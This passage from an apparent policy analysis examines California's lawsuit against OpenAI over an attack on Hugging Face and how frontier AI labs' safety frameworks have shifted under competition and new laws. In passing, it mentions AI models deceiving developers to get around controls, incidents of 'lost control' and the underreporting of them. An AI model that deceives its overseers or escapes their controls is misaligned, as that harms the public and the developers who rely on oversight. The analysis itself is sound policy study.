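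California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, but apparently not under SB 53. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) both report claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, and neither mentions SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, and that it acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents of lost control but publicly disclosed only 27.

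The Unfair Competition Law lets the state seek more remedies than SB 53, which offers only a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is much smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but Bonta is also asking for court orders to stop the practices, restitution, and the surrender of any profits from them.

The attack may also be a poor fit for SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident". Most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The attack began during a cybersecurity test and injured nobody. A court could still consider SB 53, since the Unfair Competition Law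 prohibits "unlawful" business practices in general. But this case seems unlikely to settle what a company must do when it revises a framework.

### Did one relaxation lead to another?

Anthropic adopted provisions about other developers' conduct in October 2024, Google DeepMind in February 2025 and OpenAI in April 2025. The close timing is consistent with copying, but also with three competitors separately reaching similar answers under the same pressure, and nothing they have published shows which happened. The provisions also permit action without requiring it, and OpenAI is not known to have announced any use of its own.

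The loss of government rules is an even weaker explanation. When Anthropic introduced version 3.0, it cited an "anti-regulatory political climate" alongside its argument about competitors, but it did not mention the revoked executive order. That order required reports but not safeguards, so it would not have stopped a careless rival from moving ahead. Anthropic had also widened its exception for rivals' conduct in October 2024, before the election that led to the revocation. More plausibly, the revocation and the later attempts to override state laws made binding federal rules look unlikely, and Anthropic planned accordingly. Only the company's own account supports this, and Anthropic does not say how much weight it gave the political climate.

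To show that a rival's conduct caused a relaxation, we would need evidence that the company would otherwise have kept its rule, such as an internal document or a change that followed a competitor's release and named that release. The public record contains neither, and Anthropic was acting on a forecast about its rivals.

Williams and Freund worried in March 2026 that Anthropic's change would spread, because many companies had modelled their frameworks on its policy and could use the change as an excuse to weaken them. There is little sign of this so far. Meta dropped its "Stop development" heading six weeks after version 3.0 appeared, but the rules under that heading changed much less. Google DeepMind removed its wording about putting development on hold five months before Anthropic's change and raised its recommended security standard two months after. OpenAI tightened its rules in August.

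Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI also asked that month for SB 53 to require monitoring of frontier models, during training and evaluation, for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. Engadget calls this a reversal because OpenAI opposed the bill in 2024. SB 53 was not introduced until January 2025, so Engadget probably meant SB 1047.

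The request fits the collective action argument, which can support tighter rules as well as looser ones. OpenAI had just begun paying for this kind of monitoring, and a law would make its competitors pay too. OpenAI defended itself with a related argument in November, when a spokesperson said Bonta's lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

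There is better evidence that tightening has spread, mainly through law. xAI revised its policy to fit SB 53 and then the EU code, and OpenAI wrote its governance framework for both. Both companies' stated reasons match the timing and content of their changes. Anthropic also credits its 2023 policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months, and with informing the laws in California, New York and the EU. This is Anthropic's own assessment, but the order of events supports it.

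A provision in Version 3.0 could spread stronger safeguards directly. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's protections if it has strong evidence that they work better and the cost is comparable.

The EU code's security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. So when one developer publishes the weights of a very capable model, the commitment stops applying to every company's weaker models, even though nobody has revised a threshold. The exemption is reasonable with respect to theft, since a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than a free one.
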